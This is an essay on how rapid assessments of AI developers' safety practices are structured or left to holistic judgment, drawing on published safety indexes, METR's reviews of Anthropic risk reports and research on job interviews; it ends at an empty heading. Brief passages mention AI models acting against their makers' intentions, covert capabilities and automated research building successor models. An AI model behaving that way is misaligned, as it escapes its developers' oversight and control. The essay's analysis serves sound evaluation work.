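# Structured and holistic judgment in rapid assessments of AI developers' safety maturity

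## What a rapid safety assessment is, and where structure enters

A rapid safety assessment is an expert judgment, reached in hours or days, of how well an AI developer manages the risks of its systems. These developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train large general-purpose models. The risks range from help with biological weapons or cyberattacks to a model acting outside its makers' control. Assessors work from documents, interviews or both. They need questions to ask, a way to rate the answers and a way to combine the ratings into a verdict. For each of these, the organizers can set the procedure in advance or leave it to the experts. Psychologists have studied this choice for about a century, mostly in job interviews, but it is new in assessments of AI developers.

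### Three experts, three days

Larkfield AI, an invented company, has 300 employees, sells access to a capable model and plans to release a stronger one next month. Three experts receive a dossier of evidence on the company, which contains a 24-page safety policy, the technical reports for its last two models, some blog posts, and a news story about a safety researcher who quit. On the second day they get two hours, split between the head of safety and the engineer who runs the tests before each release. By the evening of the third day they must say how mature Larkfield's safety practice is.

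The assessors will not be able to settle some questions. For example, the policy requires a board committee to review every release, and the head of safety recalls that the committee met before the last one, but nobody produces minutes. The assessors can notice a gap like this in three days, but they usually can't close it.

Several groups want the verdict anyway. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to verify. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, so officials in three states now have to judge what companies tell them. Investors want to know their exposure, and firms that build products on a developer's model want to know what liabilities they might inherit. *Evaluating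 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the users of such assessments. Insurers need something to base a price on. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that most of the public lacks the expertise to tell a sound policy from "safety washing", in which a company claims its policy is better than it is.

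A longer assessment would serve all these people better if the company did not change during it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits with access to confidential material, at four levels of depth. The lightest typically takes a few weeks and covers a single system, and the next takes at least months. But they warn that a conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" of the assessment, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

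Policies can also change after they are assessed. Stelling and colleagues reviewed more than 100 pages of policy from twelve companies and wrote over 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions. Anthropic, which scored highest, replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed, so its score describes a superseded document. Revisions can also weaken commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly grading of AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that finding to a general audience. With Larkfield's release a month away, a six-month audit will arrive too late to affect it, though a quick verdict may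 still be a bad one.

### The policy and the company

Larkfield's 24-page document is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Alaga and colleagues divide such a document into four parts, which cover the catastrophes the company worries about and how they might happen, how it tests models for the relevant capabilities, which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability, and how it will make sure its staff follow the policy. Much of the content consists of conditional promises. For example, OpenAI sets one threshold at a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

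*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they test, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold.

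A framework is evidence about a developer's safety maturity, which is how far its safety practices are defined, carried out, checked and improved. Larkfield has defined a board review of each release. It carries out the review if the committee actually meets, checks it if somebody outside the product team confirms that the release matched what the committee approved, and improves it if a failure leads to a better procedure. The 24-page framework can show that the review is defined, but little more.

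Maturity in this sense belongs to an organization, which can behave badly even when its model behaves well. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including under common adversarial tricks. Larkfield's model might score very well on this index while the company keeps the model's unreleased successor on a badly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. This can happen when the auditor looks only at the best-behaved product, or only at a well-secured public interface when the training system behind it is exposed. Conversely, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned business customers that company grades do not certify how safely any individual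 model performs.

### Questions, ratings, verdict

The organizers of the Larkfield assessment can decide separately whether to standardize what the experts ask, how they rate each answer, and how they combine the ratings.

To standardize what is asked, they write a list of items. An item is one question or practice that gets its own rating, such as "Who can stop a release, and has anyone ever done it?" Every expert then looks for an answer to that question at Larkfield and every other developer. Without a list, an expert on testing may spend both hours on test design, while a lawyer would spend them on protection for whistleblowers.

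Experts can give their ratings on an anchored scale, which includes an example of what earns each level. On the item about stopping a release, a company might score 0 if it can name nobody with the authority to do so, 2 if it names someone who reports to the head of product, and 4 if a named person outside the product side has delayed a launch and the company can show the record. Without such examples, experts give only a number or letter, and each decides for themselves what a 3 means.

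The last place structure can enter is the verdict, through a combination rule, which is a formula chosen in advance that turns several ratings into one score. Suppose Larkfield earns 4 for its tests, 3 for its safeguards, 3 for identifying risks and 0 for stopping a release. The plain average is 2.5 out of 4, which looks respectable. An expert who weighs the same four ratings in her head may decide that good tests matter little when nobody can act on the results, and call the practice immature. A rule that caps the total whenever any item is rated zero would lead to the same verdict, but only if someone had thought of the cap before seeing Larkfield.

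An assessment is fully structured when the organizers fix the items, the rating scales and the combination rule before they see any case. Holistic judgment is an overall verdict that the assessor forms without fixed items or weights. Many formats mix the two. Alaga and colleagues fix seven criteria and describe six grades from A to F, but they set no weights, although they acknowledge that the criteria are unlikely to matter equally. They prefer seven separate grades to a single score. The Future of Life Institute also fixes its items, but it lets each expert decide how to weigh them within a domain before it averages the grades. Calling an assessment "structured" is therefore not very informative without saying which parts were fixed.

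In October 2023, assessors used both extremes on the same documents. On Friday the 27th, ahead of a summit on AI safety, the UK government published 42 recommended practices, and six companies released their safety policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers, gave each company 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for maybe meeting it and 0 for failing. At least two people assigned and checked each score. The group added up each company's points, divided by the maximum of 84 and used fixed bands to convert the percentage to a letter grade. Anthropic got 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

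Four days after the release, MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) presented two holistic rankings alongside that result. One was by Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and the other was by Matthew Gray. Soares had skimmed the policies, and Gray had read them more closely. Neither used a points scale or a formula, and both drew on what they already knew about the companies.

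### Agreement and accuracy

Both readers ranked Amazon fifth and Meta last, as the points had. They placed OpenAI level with Anthropic or just behind it, while the points put OpenAI fourth. The rank correlation between the points and Soares' order is 0.81, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. That figure covers only six companies and depends heavily on the two at the bottom. Among the other four, the correlation drops to 0.32.

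The assessors did not agree at all on how high the grades should be. Soares would have failed every company, while the fixed bands gave Anthropic a B and three others a C. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues asked whether the policies met the government's list, whereas Soares asked whether they were adequate to the danger.

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same cases the same relative scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. It measures only agreement about order and spacing, so a rater who is harsher than the rest by a constant amount does not lower it. It also depends on raters judging separately. Soares at first placed Microsoft above DeepMind and switched after Gray argued the point, so their agreement on that pair is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would have been.

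Validity is the correlation between an assessment's scores and the outcome it is meant to predict. In hiring, that outcome is usually job performance. For an AI developer, it might be whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues give an example of a broken commitment. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits.

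The scores below are made up. Four raters score five developers from 0 to 10, and the last column shows how many of ten commitments each developer later keeps.

| Developer | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Q | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 6 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| T | 7 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Raters A and B give scores that correlate at 0.90, though B is two points harsher on average. But both have a validity of exactly zero, and the developer they rank last keeps the most commitments. If both work from the same dossier, and it consists mostly of what companies have written about themselves, they may be agreeing on which companies write well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own scores, which may overrate developers with detailed commitments and poor follow-through.

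Raters C and D are at odds over T, whom one scores 2 and the other 9, and their scores correlate at only 0.41. Yet their validities are 0.65 and 0.62. Disagreement has not made them useless, though it does limit how good either can be. Think of a rating as the sum of a part that both raters pick up from the case and an error peculiar to the rater. If the errors are random, two raters' scores can correlate only through the shared part, and the reliability is the share of the variation in scores that this part accounts for. The outcome, too, can correlate only with the shared part. Hence:

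validity = √reliability × (correlation between the shared part and the outcome)

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. For C and D that limit is √0.41, or 0.64, and their validity in this made-up example reaches it because their shared part follows the outcome perfectly. For A and B the limit is 0.95, but their validity is zero because the last factor is zero. An organizer who measures only agreement could not tell that A and B are the worse pair.

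### Why the job interview

Finding out would require a record of outcomes, and few outcomes have been recorded for AI developers. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, and many of their commitments concern capabilities that no model had when the company made them. Employers, by contrast, interview many applicants, hire some and later see how they perform, so psychologists can calculate how well different interview formats predict job performance.

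The situations also have much in common. An interviewer has perhaps an hour with someone who badly wants the job, and must use that hour and a CV the applicant wrote to predict conduct months or years away. Larkfield's three experts must predict what a company will do when a release date conflicts with a safety commitment, based on a dossier the company mostly wrote and two hours with staff who want a good verdict. A company differs from an applicant in ways that limit the comparison, but no other body of research has tested so directly how fixing the questions, scales or formula affects short assessments like these.

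## How published assessments turn evidence into grades

Several organizations already assess AI developers in public, and they differ widely in what they fix in advance. For example, they would treat Larkfield's board review, for which nobody could produce the minutes, in different ways. Larkfield would get most of the available points for it under one published format. It might lose part of a grade under another, though no outsider could work out how much, and under a third the assessors would ask for the minutes.

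### Scoring the document

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, carried out the most heavily structured of these assessments. They rated twelve safety frameworks on 65 items they derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The items form four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, treats them (with security measures and safeguards, for example) and governs the whole process. Each item has a checklist. To do well on one item, a company must set out the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, though it may describe a scenario instead of giving a number.

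Raters choose among seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think that telling absence from a bare mention takes more precision than telling the middle grades apart. A framework that never mentions a practice gets 0%. One that addresses it partially, with sparse details, gets 25%, and one that addresses it "moderately", with important gaps, gets 50%. These descriptions are the same for all 65 items, so a rater must work out from the checklist what "partially" means for internal audit or for risk tolerance. The team concedes that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp, and that reasonable people might disagree about an ambiguous passage.

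One researcher gave the first scores in three of the four groups, and a second did so in the fourth, governance. Two others then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. Readers can look up the reasoning and quotations behind each of the 780 scores, which is more than most assessments offer. But because the reviewers started from existing scores, there are no two independent sets of ratings from which to calculate inter-rater reliability.

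A formula then calculates the grade. The team weighted each item by how important it judged the item to be, and the four groups count equally. On a few items, companies can earn the same points in two ways. For example, a company that does no robust testing itself can still earn full marks by having outsiders do it.

Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, the Emirati company G42 24% (SaferAI had helped write its framework), Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The scores are low partly because the team deliberately chose an aspirational standard. But the team also calculated that a company adopting the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each item would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from missing commitments that at least one developer has already made.

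Larkfield's board review would score well in this format. Its framework names a committee and requires it to approve every release, so a rater could quote that requirement and award perhaps 75%. The raters would not notice that the minutes are missing, because they read only frameworks.

SaferAI considered all public documents for its first ratings, in 2024. It later restricted the evidence because large companies publish more documents and because a research paper may describe something the company did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic wrote about open-ended red-teaming, in which people attack a model without a fixed list of harms to look for. If its current framework leaves the practice out, a rater can't tell whether it continued. The restriction makes the comparison fairer and the scores easier to check, but it also limits the scores to what a company has defined on paper.

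Even there, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, the scores reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. A company can score well for defining danger thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It can also earn points for promising an outside audit even if it then hires an auditor who lacks the expertise.

Alaga and colleagues tried to make the rating itself reflect quality. Their 2024 rubric has seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment (whether the people who carry out the framework have the means to do so), transparency and external scrutiny. The criteria are divided into 21 indicators, such as safety margins and stress testing under robustness. Grades run from A for a gold standard to F for a substandard framework. A framework that sets a threshold too high should lose marks for credibility, if the rater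 knows enough to notice. No formula turns the indicators into a grade, so two raters who notice the same flaw may still deduct different amounts for it.

The rubric also doesn't specify who does the rating or what evidence they see. Alaga and colleagues suggested surveying experts, who would each grade alone; running a Delphi study, in which experts grade anonymously, look at the group's answers and then grade again; or commissioning an audit. Experts in a survey might not know about Larkfield's missing minutes, while an auditor with access to the company's records might find them decisive, even though both would grade the same seven criteria.

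Stelling and colleagues point out that the rubric's inventors proposed it but did not apply it, and that a heading like "robustness" does not specify which practices would satisfy it. They expect frameworks that score well on their 65 items to score well on the broader rubric. This is plausible for transparency, since many of the items reward a company for being explicit. It is less plausible for credibility, because a company could earn points for having thresholds even if those thresholds are poor.

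### Grading the company

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their practices as well as the commitments in their frameworks. Its AI Safety Index for summer 2026 covers nine companies and sorts the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Reviewers give one letter grade per domain rather than rating each indicator.

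The institute's staff compiled the dossier using the same search procedure for each company. They drew on the companies' own documents, safety benchmarks, research papers and news reports, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but xAI did not, for the first time. Developers have also become less cooperative with Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores them on disclosure. A dossier like this would include the news story about the safety researcher who quit Larkfield, although SaferAI's raters would ignore that story. It would mention the missing minutes only if Larkfield admitted to the gap or somebody leaked it.

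Seven experts received the evidence on June 3, and the institute published the results in July. The panel included governance specialists and machine learning professors such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Each graded only domains that matched their expertise. The grading sheets described absolute standards, so a company could not get a good grade merely by beating weak competitors.

Besides weighing the indicators, the experts had to decide how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. SaferAI applies a fixed rule, scoring a practice 0% if a company's framework never mentions it. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it gives the same score to a company that follows a practice without mentioning it as to one that doesn't follow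 it at all. The Index's reviewers can distinguish between the two when they have some reason to, but the grade doesn't show which reviewers did so.

After the reviewers submit their grades, the institute calculates the overall score without further judgment. It converts each letter to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains. Because the domains have equal weight, the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing. Anthropic's domain grades range from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety, a domain that six of the nine companies failed.

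The last column of the table below gives the letter grade whose value is closest to each company's overall score. This column is not in the Index.

| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Published grade | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
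| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The published grades are all consistent with rounding down. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 of a point. If the same scores had been rounded to the nearest letter grade, Anthropic would have received a B-, two of the three failing companies would have passed, and eWeek could not have reported that no major lab scored above a C+.

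Small changes between editions can also look larger than they are. In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. By summer, OpenAI's score had fallen by 0.03, which lowered its grade from C+ to C and put a downward arrow next to its name. Google DeepMind's score had fallen by 0.07, but its grade was still C. The summer edition is also inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, which is C in the table and C+ in the text, and Axios reported the C.

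Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in winter to B- in summer, a more puzzling change because the company had by then dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others may have given more weight to the framework's detail and its provisions for outside review, which the Index praises. The panel had also changed, with two members leaving and one joining. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the returning reviewers had become more generous or the new panel had different standards.

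Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman, 2025), used a formula, whereas the Index uses a panel. It listed actions that companies could take to improve safety and scored what they were publicly known to be doing. Stein-Perlman weighted the actions and their categories by importance and by how informative they were. The front page said, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". When Stein-Perlman announced the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why it had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing or any substitute then available. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

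### Reviewing from inside

An assessor with access to staff and internal records can ask about missing information instead of having to decide what silence means. METR had such access to Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model.

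METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used no rating scale and no combination rule. The section it reviewed, from a report Anthropic published in August, covered the danger that AI systems could take over research and development, including building their successors. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold already.

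The second half of that verdict depended on documents the public could not see. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The company was much less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". None of SaferAI's 65 items could have exposed this discrepancy, because the problem was not a missing commitment. The Index's reviewers could not have found it either, because the institute has to assume that official reports are truthful.

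A reviewer inside the company still partly follows the company's plan. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue its section on misalignment, meaning models acting against their makers' intentions. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the last is that there is little risk of somebody deliberately building a misaligned model. Like the items in a structured assessment, these claims give the reviewer a list of things to check. But the company wrote the list, so a reviewer who goes through it claim by claim may miss a danger that it leaves out.

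METR has shown that it can look beyond the argument it is given. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, which concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. It also found serious problems with a survey of how staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because further evidence had come in since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

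A single grade probably could not have expressed this, because a high grade would have endorsed a poor argument and a low one would have suggested that the model was dangerous. The poor argument matters more when judging safety maturity, because a company that reaches the right answer on weak evidence may be wrong about its next model.

Inside access, however, can make an assessment harder for readers to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on the same day as the November review, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and had negotiated the right to disclose when a finding depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but have to trust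 METR about what is in them. SaferAI's raters saw far less evidence, but readers can check nearly all of it.

METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR described its view that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as a guess. This is holistic judgment, although METR labeled it as such and kept it separate from its calculations. Another team with the same access might well have guessed differently.

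The process took eleven weeks, too long to be useful before Larkfield's release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a lighter review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had no access to the wider data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions. A review like this might fit into Larkfield's three days, but three experts who read only Larkfield's internal account of its safety would learn about the missing minutes only if Larkfield had mentioned them.

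### Comparing the rankings

METR's reviews don't rank developers, but the scored formats do, and their results for Meta differ. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They note that AI Lab Watch also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but gave Meta only 5%.

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch grade Meta and Google DeepMind differently mostly because they count different things. Meta's framework describes how the company's models might contribute to particular catastrophes and makes detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework has more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI's raters mark down. AI Lab Watch looked at a much wider range of conduct. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman's scores for Google DeepMind were 13% for sharing information about risks and 26% for planning for dangerous capabilities, while Meta's were zero for both.

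Stelling and colleagues therefore regard the assessments as complementary, since they measure different things. That is fair, but an investor who wants to know which company manages risk better still has to choose. The one-point gap is little help, because it would reverse if the treatment of risks made up 40% of the total instead of 25% and the other three groups shared the rest equally.

The Index can be compared with SaferAI's ratings for only five companies. The Index's winter 2025 edition is the closer in date to SaferAI's assessment. The institute stopped collecting evidence for that edition on November 8, 2025, and SaferAI's assessment closed before Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. The table shows each company's rank among the five.

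| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 |

To get the rank correlation, take the difference between a company's two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. For SaferAI and the winter Index, Meta contributes 4, Google DeepMind and xAI contribute 1 each, and the other two contribute nothing. With *n* companies and differences *d*:

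rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7

A correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence of agreement when only five companies are ranked. Of the 120 possible rankings, 14 would match SaferAI's order at least as well, so a random ranking would do so about one time in nine. The figure also depends on two near-ties. In the winter Index, xAI led Meta by 1.17 to 1.10. Swapping those two raises the correlation to 0.9, and also swapping Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking raises it to 1. The summer edition gives 0.9 without any swaps, because xAI's score had nearly halved and Meta's had risen. With only five companies, the comparison establishes little more than that both formats put Anthropic and OpenAI on top.

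Even this agreement is weaker evidence because the two assessments are not independent. The Future of Life Institute bases its safety frameworks domain on indicators that SaferAI developed and underlying evidence that SaferAI provided. In another domain, the institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a weakness in OpenAI's framework, the Index's reviewers could easily have overlooked it too.

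The reviewers set the grades themselves, and their results differed from SaferAI's. The winter edition's frameworks domain has the same four headings as SaferAI's ratings, but the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each, and Meta and xAI a D+ each. SaferAI's formula had put Google DeepMind 14 points behind Anthropic and one point behind Meta. In the summer edition, the panel also graded Google DeepMind above Meta, with a C to Meta's C-.

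## Fixed questions: what interview structure adds to prediction

None of these comparisons can show whether a fixed list of questions makes an assessment more accurate. Psychologists can check this in hiring, where structured interviews predict job performance better on average than unstructured ones. Psychologists disagree about how much better, though, and some structured interviews predict very little.

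### How a structured interview works

An employer begins by studying the job. If a bank finds that its branch staff regularly face angry customers, it writes a question about angry customers and asks every applicant that question.

Researchers favor two types of question. Interviewers can ask what applicants did in a real situation, such as the last time a customer shouted at them (a past-behavior question), or what they would do in an imagined one (a situational question). Early situational questions posed a dilemma, which was meant to make it harder for applicants to guess which answer the employer wanted. In 1980, for example, Latham and colleagues asked sawmill workers to choose between going to work and caring for sick relatives. Many later researchers left the dilemma out.

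Interviewers also ask either no follow-up questions or only those they planned beforehand. Unplanned follow-ups can bring out useful detail, but they give applicants different interviews. Finally, the interviewer rates each answer separately, often on an anchored scale, instead of forming one impression at the end.

These are only the best-known elements. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) starts with an established list of 15 and adds three from recent research, such as recording the interview and cutting the small talk before it. It also examines 104 interviews described in publications from 1997 to 2010, which used about six of the original 15 elements on average. The table shows how common some of them were.

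| Element | Share of interviews |
|---|---|
| Better types of question, such as past-behavior or situational | 78% |
| Same questions for every applicant | 74% |
| Questions based on a study of the job | 71% |
| Separate rating for each answer | 71% |
| Anchored rating scale | 66% |
| Training for interviewers | 52% |
| Limited follow-up questions | 27% |
| Formula for combining ratings | 11% |
| No discussion of applicants between interviews | 4% |

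In a quarter of these interviews, interviewers apparently didn't ask everyone the same questions, although some may have done so without the publication mentioning it. Only 11% used a formula, so the research on structured interviews is mostly about fixed questions and separate ratings, and contains little evidence on combination rules. It also can't isolate how much fixed questions improve prediction, because employers who fix the questions usually change the ratings and train the interviewers as well.

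### The older estimates

*The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) combined 245 correlations from studies of 86,311 people. Of these, 160, covering 25,244 people, concerned job performance. After statistical corrections, structured interviews had an average validity of 0.44 and unstructured ones 0.33. The raw correlations were 0.24 and 0.18.

The advantage of structured interviews may have been larger in everyday hiring. A researcher can't calculate a correlation unless the interviewer writes down a rating, and many employers who chat with applicants never do. McDaniel and colleagues therefore suspected that the "unstructured" interviews in their data were more structured than most unstructured interviews in practice.

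However, structure made little difference to predictions of how well people would do in training, with validities of 0.34 for structured interviews and 0.36 for unstructured ones. This result is less certain than it looks because a single study supplied 37,862 of the 47,576 people behind the unstructured figure.

Extra information may also make interviewers' predictions worse. Interviewers who had seen applicants' cognitive ability test scores predicted job performance less well than those who had not (0.26 against 0.45). For most of the studies, however, nobody knew whether the interviewers had seen the scores.

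Four years later, Schmidt and Hunter published a summary of hiring methods that has since been cited more than 6,500 times. It gave 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. These figures come from the same collection of studies, but only from those in which supervisors rated performance specifically for the research. Such ratings are probably more accurate than those in company files, which may affect pay and promotion. That left 36 of the 106 correlations for structured interviews and nine of the 39 for unstructured ones, and those nine covered just 531 people.

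### Correcting for the people nobody hired

An employer can compare interview scores with later performance only for the people it hired. If it hired those who interviewed best, their scores will all be fairly high, and the differences among them will predict performance poorly. The correlation between scores and performance will then be lower among employees than it would have been among all the applicants, an effect psychologists call range restriction.

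They can correct for it if they know how much the scores narrowed. Let *r* be the correlation among the people hired, and *U* the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If the employer hired on interview scores alone:

corrected validity = *U* × *r* / √(1 + *r*² × (*U*² − 1))

Schmidt and Hunter's figures started from raw correlations of 0.28 for structured interviews and 0.21 for unstructured ones. Correcting for noise in supervisors' ratings raises these to 0.37 and 0.27. Putting McDaniel and colleagues' estimate of *U*, 1.47, into the formula then gives 0.51 and 0.38.

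The formula is uncontroversial, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) to applying 1.47 to every study. That figure came from only 14 estimates, and researchers can normally calculate *U* only when they have scores for a pool of applicants. In many studies, researchers instead interview current employees, whom the company hired earlier by some other method, and compare the interview scores with their current job performance. Because the new interview did not decide who got the job, it can't have directly narrowed the range of its own scores.

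Hiring by another method may narrow the range of interview scores indirectly, but usually not by much. Suppose a company hires the top half of its applicants by interview score. The standard deviation of the interview scores falls to 0.60 of what it was, and *U* is 1.67. If the company instead hires the top half on a written test, and test scores correlate at 0.5 with interview scores, the standard deviation of the interview scores falls only to 0.92 of what it was, and *U* is 1.09.

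According to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), about 80% of the studies in meta-analyses of hiring methods use current employees. Applying a correction that suits only the other 20% to all the studies will therefore make most methods look better than they are. McDaniel and colleagues did not report how many of their studies used current employees, so Sackett and colleagues left the correction out. They accepted that their result might be slightly too low because the old correction could be much too high.

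### Why the gap widened

Leaving out the correction lowers both estimates and narrows the gap between them from 0.13 to 0.10. But Sackett and colleagues estimated 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, a gap of 0.23. The wider gap came from newer studies in a 2014 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues. Only ten of the 91 studies in its main analyses had also been in the 1994 collection.

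| Evidence | Structured | Unstructured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Same studies without the range correction | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Huffcutt and colleagues' newer studies, with revised corrections | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Average, weighted by number of people | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The weighted average for unstructured interviews is close to the newer figure because the older figure comes from so few people, so the choice of studies matters. All 39 of the older correlations for unstructured interviews cover 9,330 people and give a validity of 0.23 before any range correction, compared with 0.31 for all the older structured ones. Including that larger group in the average would have made the gap between structured and unstructured interviews smaller. But an earlier meta-analysis, by Wiesner and Cronshaw in 1988, found an even larger gap,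 with 0.63 for structured interviews and 0.20 for unstructured ones.

Levashina and colleagues count twelve meta-analyses on the subject and report that they consistently find an advantage for structure. The estimated size of that advantage varies far more, so the 0.23 is best read as one estimate among several.

A validity of 0.42 is useful but modest. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the applicant with the higher structured interview score will be the better performer in about 64% of randomly chosen pairs. The figure is 56% for an unstructured interview with a validity of 0.19, and 50% for a coin toss.

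### The dispute over the correction

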